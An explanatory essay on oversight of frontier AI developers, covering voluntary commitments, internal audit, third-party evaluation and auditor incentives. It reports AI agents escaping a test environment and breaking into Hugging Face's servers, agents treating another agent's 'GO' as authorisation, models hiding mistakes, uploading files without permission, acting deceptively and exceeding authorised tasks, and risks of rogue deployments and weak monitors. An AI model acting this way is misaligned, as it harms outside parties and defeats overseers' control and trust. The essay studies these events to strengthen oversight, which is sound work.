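In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights, letting outsiders report flaws and publishing what the models can and can't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned each commitment into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

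*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave OpenAI the highest score, 83%, but the average was only 52%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scores zero for protecting its weights may have good security but have disclosed nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company can also score well by publishing a lot about mediocre work. The study therefore measures how far outsiders can confirm that a company kept its promises, not whether it did. It also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because the companies might have done the same things without them. People who spoke to Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still thought the commitments were a good first step, because they were quicker and more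 flexible than legislation.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. By December 2025, METR's list included published policies from twelve of the 20 signers. The signers had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Only eight of the policies included conditions for halting development, so fewer than half of the signers had put that promise in their policies.

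Some policies came late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish within three months, but took until August.

Safety reports on individual models have also been late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a report and published one in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for these reports, so a late one is not clearly a breach. A late report still defeats much of the purpose, because the public is already using the model by the time outsiders can read about its dangers.

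## Internal safety review and internal audit

A safety policy has no effect until employees apply it to a particular model. Somebody has to run the tests, decide what a bad result means and sometimes tell colleagues that they can't release a model they have spent months on.

### The three-lines model

Banks and many other large companies organise their internal checks using the three-lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. The teams whose work creates a risk are responsible for managing it and run the daily controls. A separate risk team scrutinises and challenges how they do this. Internal audit examines how well both are working and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks.

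Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days and runs an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as the developer intends. The test has 500 tasks that the model can finish only by exceeding its permissions. The company allows the model to do this in at most five tasks (1%), but the model does so in 20.

The development team is responsible for handling this problem. It has to report the result, give up the release date and look for the cause. It retrains the model and repeats the test, and the model now exceeds its permissions in only three tasks.

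The risk function shouldn't accept that result yet, because the model may only have learned to recognise those 500 tasks. Its staff write 500 new ones, and the model fails 15 of them, or 3%. They send both results to the chief executive and recommend against release.

Internal audit examines how the company decided whether to release the model, but does not make that decision. The auditors check, for example, whether the first result reached the chief executive unaltered and whether anyone pressed the risk staff to skip the new tasks. If the chief executive ignored the company's own limit, the auditors tell the board. An audit takes weeks, so it would probably finish too late to affect this release, but it could change how the company handles the next failure.

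OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to managers, is the closest thing to a risk function that the company has described. Under its governance framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, so a later reviewer has specific reasoning to check. But the group is made up of leaders from across the company, so some of them may be judging their own teams' work.

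### How internal audit could work at a frontier developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices: what to audit, who does it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

Auditors can examine a model, the systems around it (such as access controls and incident response) or how the company makes decisions. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings soon go out of date as people discover new ways around its safeguards. Findings about decision-making last longer and cost less to obtain, but they can miss technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known security flaws unrepaired, which attackers exploited in 2017. The paper therefore favours combining all three kinds of audit.

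A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. The paper favors an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. Companies in other industries usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. The paper cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. It suggests keeping the annual cycle for decision-making, checking fast-changing areas more often, and adding unscheduled reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident.

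Access is harder to settle. Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need, but every extra person who can reach a model's weights is another possible source of theft. The paper sorts information into four types:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little security risk, and auditors should have all of it.
- Procedural information covers how the controls should work.
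- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow the procedures. At Boeing, audits of actual practice found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures for the 737 MAX.
- Technical information includes logs, test results and the weights. Auditors could study it in a secure room for a limited time, or only the chief audit executive could see the most sensitive parts.

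Auditors who can't see enough should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see employees checking their own employer as "marking one's own homework". They propose that auditors report directly to the board, work apart from the product and safety teams, and have no incentives tied to releasing models. They also propose that anyone who helped design a control wait before auditing it, and that outside specialists join the most important reviews.

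These measures would make auditors fairly independent of managers, but not of whoever controls the board. An auditor at SpaceX would report to directors whom Elon Musk can replace. The public would also have to take the findings on trust unless the company published them. The paper's evidence comes from professional standards and other industries, and its ratings of cost and disruption are the researchers' judgments. It does not report on a working audit function at any frontier developer.

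No frontier developer appears to have announced an internal audit function that covers catastrophic risks from its models. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Alphabet and Meta almost certainly have auditors for their financial controls. At Anthropic, an internal stress-testing team reviewed a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, but such a review is closer to the work of a risk function than to an audit. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and establish an independent audit. The institute also found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without the agreement of top managers.

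The European Union's code of practice may change this. It requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board, but it lets each company decide what form the check takes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models later gained administrator access to one of the company's own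 research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet when it should have had no access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
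- On 5 July a second alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded. Staff closed the security holes they found, but the leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in.

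The company therefore had about six weeks between the first warning and the break-in. Its main failure was that people who had seen part of the problem did not inform those who could have understood the rest. A risk function whose approval was required for any restart after unexplained internet access might have connected the May and July observations, or it might have accepted the same reassurances as the staff on call.

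OpenAI already had AI systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident, so the monitoring it had in July might have done worse. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June staff let the test continue.

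OpenAI's new rules address this more directly by specifying which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. After a very severe alert, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the staff looked for a reason to stop the test.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's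 safety policy requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if the company never plans to release it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported the pause. Mowshowitz quotes Altman telling Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

An incident soon tested the stronger controls. On 20 September an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

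This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice the break-in, but still much slower than the 30-minute rule requires. Either the staff did not treat the alert as one of the most severe or they did not follow the rule. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Because that system depends on somebody giving the order, the company has also made jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

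OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The company gave up a planned launch because of a test result, as a safety review is meant to allow. The delay was short, though, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay.

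### Safety cases and review stages

A test can show that a model failed, but not that it is safe. A safety case requires more than passing tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptably low.

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a model in training can't reach the internet. It has two barriers, and tests suggest that each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 attempts:

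0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But if both barriers depend on the same software, one flaw could defeat both, and they might fail together as often as once in 100 attempts. A good safety case must state the assumption that the barriers fail independently and give evidence for it. A reviewer could then challenge that assumption instead of just noting that both barriers had passed their tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI has therefore adopted safety cases as a goal but has not claimed to produce them to that standard.

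OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. A review held only before public release would come too late to address the dangers of staff use, when the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

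日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. If the group's involvement is optional, the strength of a review depends partly on who decides whether to involve the group.

### What outsiders could confirm

The damage in July is well documented because the victim, Hugging Face, also investigated it. It published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research, separately examined how the agents had behaved.

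That investigation examined the agents, not OpenAI's managers. The account of why staff let the test continue in June comes from OpenAI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised the company's own report for lacking self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. An internal auditor would have been well placed to examine both.

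| Event in 2026 | When the checks worked | Evidence from outside OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | After the harm, despite warnings since May | Hugging Face's report on the damage; METR and Redwood's study of the agents |
| Training pause, August | After the break-in, but before Astra's release | Press reports that rely on OpenAI's statements |
| Internet access, September | After the agent got out, with no damage reported | Press reports that rely on OpenAI's account |
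| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Before release | Press reports on the test results |

OpenAI has begun to disclose more. On 16 September it described six further incidents, including models hiding their mistakes and uploading files to public websites without permission. The earliest had happened the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its own insufficient security controls. OpenAI now promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other companies, which would probably include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, will take longer. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, outside assessors have also worked inside the company since November.

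### When AI agents do the work

The three-lines model assumes that people do the work and that other people can review it. If a developer runs 10,000 agents, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and each takes one action a minute, together they take 600,000 actions an hour. If a person needs five minutes to review an action, reviewing them all would take 50,000 people. If an AI monitor flags one action in 1,000, 50 people can review the flagged actions, but they won't see any that the monitor misses.

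OpenAI already works roughly this way. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and further automated investigation, all before the human response. A reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model it reviews, particularly if the developer trained both in similar ways. Gomez and colleagues also note that automated audit tools must themselves be audited, which could lead to an infinite regress.

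Agents can also mistake one another's encouragement for permission. During the July break-in, one agent paused after reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, according to OpenAI. Some other agents refused to take part, but that did not stop the attack.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) uses software and consulting tasks to examine why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having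 a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.

The finding about mutual criticism is a problem for a developer that hopes its agents will serve as their own risk function. The successful remedies resemble OpenAI's new rules on who must respond to an alert. But the tasks in the study did not include decisions about releasing a frontier model. An AI agent acting as safety lead also can't answer to a board or a court as a manager can, so a named person would still have to be responsible for what the agents do.

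That person needs to know how much misbehaviour the monitors miss. An internal auditor could secretly plant 200 examples of misbehaviour among the agents' actions and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 190, it misses 5%. At that rate, if agents misbehave 600 times a day, about 30 cases a day would go unnoticed. OpenAI runs similar tests with recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An auditor who chose the examples independently could report the miss rate directly to the board. However, the monitor might do much worse on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

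## Outside evaluations and audits

Internal auditors report to the board, so the public normally learns only what the company decides to publish. Outside evaluators and auditors can publish their own conclusions, within the limits of their agreements with the developer. These agreements vary widely in what outsiders may see and publish.

### Tests, reviews and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In 2025 METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety policies, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release to see whether it posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning during the tests. This helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. But METR's confidence depended partly on OpenAI's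 answers to a checklist of questions, so wrong answers could have led METR to a false conclusion even if it ran every test correctly.

In a review, outsiders read a company's argument that its risks are low and judge whether the evidence supports it. They may agree that the risks are low but still reject the argument.

An audit covers more than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a third party rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information to do this.

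Suppose a developer says that nobody can copy a model's weights without approval from two colleagues. Testing the model would not show whether this is true. A reviewer might notice that the company's report gives no evidence for it. An auditor would pick 50 instances of copying from the access logs, check that each had both approvals, and perhaps try to make a copy with only one approval.

Most outside work at frontier developers so far has consisted of evaluations and reviews. METR, which has done much of it, has said it never meant to claim that it had audited anyone.

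### Four levels of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true, provided by someone who has checked it. The assurance an audit provides depends on what the auditors had to take on trust, and readers of a favourable report often can't tell what that was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
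| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Largely the information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | Risks across the full range of systems and internal processes | No |
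| AAL-4 | No assumption that the company is honest | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | No |

Suppose a company says its filter blocks dangerous biology questions. Auditors at the lowest level could try to get past the filter in the version they received, but would have to assume that customers use the same version. With AAL-2 access, they could compare that version with deployment records and question the engineers separately. At AAL-4, they would have to rule out forged records and rehearsed answers. Doing so would probably require tamper-proof records of what runs on the company's computers, which nobody can yet produce for a whole frontier developer.

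The proposal covers misuse of models, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It asks auditors to examine models that only staff use, since these can cause harm without reaching a customer. Depending on the level, auditors might need access to a model's internals, records of its training, details of how the company divides computing power between projects, board papers and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

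Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. For example, a finding that a company's monitoring works would lapse when the company replaced the monitor. Otherwise, a company could cite a favourable audit long after changing what the auditors had approved.

Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that could carry out audits or benefit from demand for them, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. This gives them a reason to think auditing is necessary and achievable, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

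### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR assessed this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared both the public and unredacted drafts with METR, then supplied more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) found the company's redactions "justified on balance". Both the report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic could use this process to fix weak arguments before anyone else read them, but it also gave the company chances to talk METR out of criticisms.

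In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy, and considered the evidence generally clear. By then it also had its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, so it was not relying only on Anthropic's tests.

METR was much more critical in May. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the relevant section adequately supported this conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility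 that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. An outsider who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problem, and the same reasoning might have failed badly on a more capable model.

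*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, covers another danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The three METR researchers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the researchers did not change any of their conclusions while Anthropic was reading the draft.

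*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in mid-July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

The outside reviewers also saw passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, including past examples of worrying behaviour and how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended publishing four of the redacted items.

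### The pilot with four companies

Anthropic had written the reports that METR reviewed, so it had also chosen the questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead began with METR's own question of whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment". METR uses this term for a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

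Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed means, motive and opportunity by asking what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

METR concluded that agents at these companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have made such deployments very hard to shut down, though METR expected this to change substantially within months. METR did not report that any rogue deployment had happened, but its warning looked reasonable by July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

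Two related projects were closer to an audit, because METR tried to defeat the safeguards itself. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it published results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it conducted with a Redwood Research employee. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

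### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

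*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the evaluation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so the public cannot know whether the answer would have embarrassed the company.

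Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. A year's worth of progress at the old rate would take a little over nine months at 1.3 times that rate and four months at 3 times.

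One piece of evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how difficult the tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

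METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this estimate little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

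Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, under a contractual right to remove non-public information. METR could say when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it listed in general terms what it could not describe, including estimates of improvements in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

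Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the danger that METR was studying. But that account is also commercially valuable, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

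### The August report and the "factor of 2"

While it had this access, METR also checked a report that Anthropic had published in August. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had the private version, agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the private version was less definite than the public one about the speedup.

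According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was slightly below a factor of two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

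The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not plainly false. But Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a threshold, and readers would have learned that the company was below it without learning that the company was unsure. METR found this out only because it could compare the public report with the other version.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

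On 15 October 2026, while that assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who use company equipment and office space. They can watch training and safeguards in operation instead of waiting for a finished model or a written report.

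春夏冬 reports that the METR evaluators have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with a few exceptions, including customers' data, legally privileged documents and the internal design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. The evaluators may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

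The table compares this arrangement with the earlier ones.

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do about publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot with four companies | Each company's best internal models and non-public facts about their use | Withdraw silently, or redact its own non-public information, but not veto the joint report |
| October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
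| Eleven-week assessment | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, and staff in interviews | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded team | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Require removal of information in agreed categories, but not veto publication |

METR's access grew over the year, but its freedom to publish did not grow steadily with it. Even with the embedded team, Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into an agreed category for removal. METR may then state what access it had and whether it thinks a removal was justified. Without this right, readers could not tell whether an evaluator was silent about a topic because it found nothing or because the company had cut the finding.

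Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can have it punished. Gyges is right about the difference in authority. Embedded evaluators can check and inform, but they can't restrain anyone. They may still tell the public about a problem the company would have kept to itself, if they are willing and their contract allows it.

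### Working relationships and silent exit

In its report on the four-company pilot, METR wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

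Leaving out weak or marginal claims is normal good practice. But an evaluator who fears losing access may begin to judge more claims weak or marginal, and readers can't inspect the claims it leaves out. METR also noted in November that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access.

Gyges makes a broader case against METR's independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges can't prove that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned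 it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Ties like these would probably disqualify a financial auditor. They have not stopped METR from publishing findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. In May, METR found the argument inadequate, and in November it judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold. This record matters more than the social ties. But it doesn't include anything METR decided not to publish, and Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of the critical reviews.

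The pilot's rules allowed a more serious distortion, because any company could withdraw silently any time before approving the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the public would not have known.

To see how much difference this can make, suppose auditors examine 100 companies, 70 sound and 30 unsound. A sound company passes 95% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time.

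| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 66.5 | 3.5 | 70 |
| Unsound | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 72.5 | 27.5 | 100 |

If the auditors publish everything, readers learn a lot. About 92% of the companies that pass are sound (66.5 out of 72.5), compared with 13% of those that fail (3.5 out of 27.5).

If companies can keep failures unpublished, the public sees none of the 27.5 bad results, and every published report is favourable. A pass is still good evidence about the company that got it. But suppose another 100 companies, with the same mix of sound and unsound, have never been audited. The public can't tell them from the companies that failed. Of the 127.5 companies without a public report, 73.5 (about 58%) are sound. A company that failed therefore looks far safer than it is, while honest companies that haven't been audited look worse than they should.

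Companies can also exploit secrecy by trying again. If an unsound company can hire five auditors in turn, keep the failures to itself and publish the first pass, its chance of getting one is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This assumes that the auditors make mistakes independently. If all 100 companies did it, about 20 of the 30 unsound ones would have a favourable report, and so would nearly all of the sound ones. The proportion of passing companies that are sound would fall from 92% to 78%, even though no auditor had become less careful or honest.

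Two rules that are fairly easy to follow would prevent most of this. Companies would have to announce each audit before it starts, and auditors would be free to say that a company had withdrawn. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from picking auditors likely to favour them. METR could announce a withdrawal without revealing any trade secret, so the usual argument for redactions does not justify letting companies withdraw without public notice. The best argument for allowing it is that the four companies might not have joined the pilot otherwise.

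### When the audited company pays

An auditor has a stronger conflict of interest if the company it examines also chooses and pays it. Even if the company never asks for a false report, auditors can see that those who deliver bad news lose clients to those who don't.

The best-known test of this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tried a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

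The researchers chose 233 of the factories at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (specks of soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions varied). The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

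The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of the other changes. But it does show that a corrupted audit system can look normal for years, and that people who had submitted false reports could do honest work once their incentives changed.

Part of this applies to AI. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. Like Gujarat's auditors, Accenture therefore has a client it would not want to lose. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that the money should eventually come from a fund with several contributors or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Such a fund would resemble Gujarat's if someone other than the developers chose the auditors.

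The repeat measurements may be harder to copy for AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. But no instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developers, so two honest evaluators could disagree widely. They could still repeat each other's work on narrower questions, such as whether a survey summary matches the answers or whether a monitor catches planted misbehaviour.

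Random assignment also requires several auditors who could each do the job. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of factories, but AI has a handful of leading developers and few groups with the right skills. An evaluator that will need access to the same company again next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the assignment was random.

The Gujarat factories also faced a regulator that could penalise them. An accurate report on an AI developer might change nothing if nobody acts on it. The Gujarat result probably applies to the honesty of AI audit reports, but there is much weaker evidence that honest reports alone would make developers safer.

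METR raises its own money instead of taking direct payment from developers. It says it obtained commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This means it doesn't risk losing a fee, but developers could still withdraw its access.

### Secrecy, cost and false comfort

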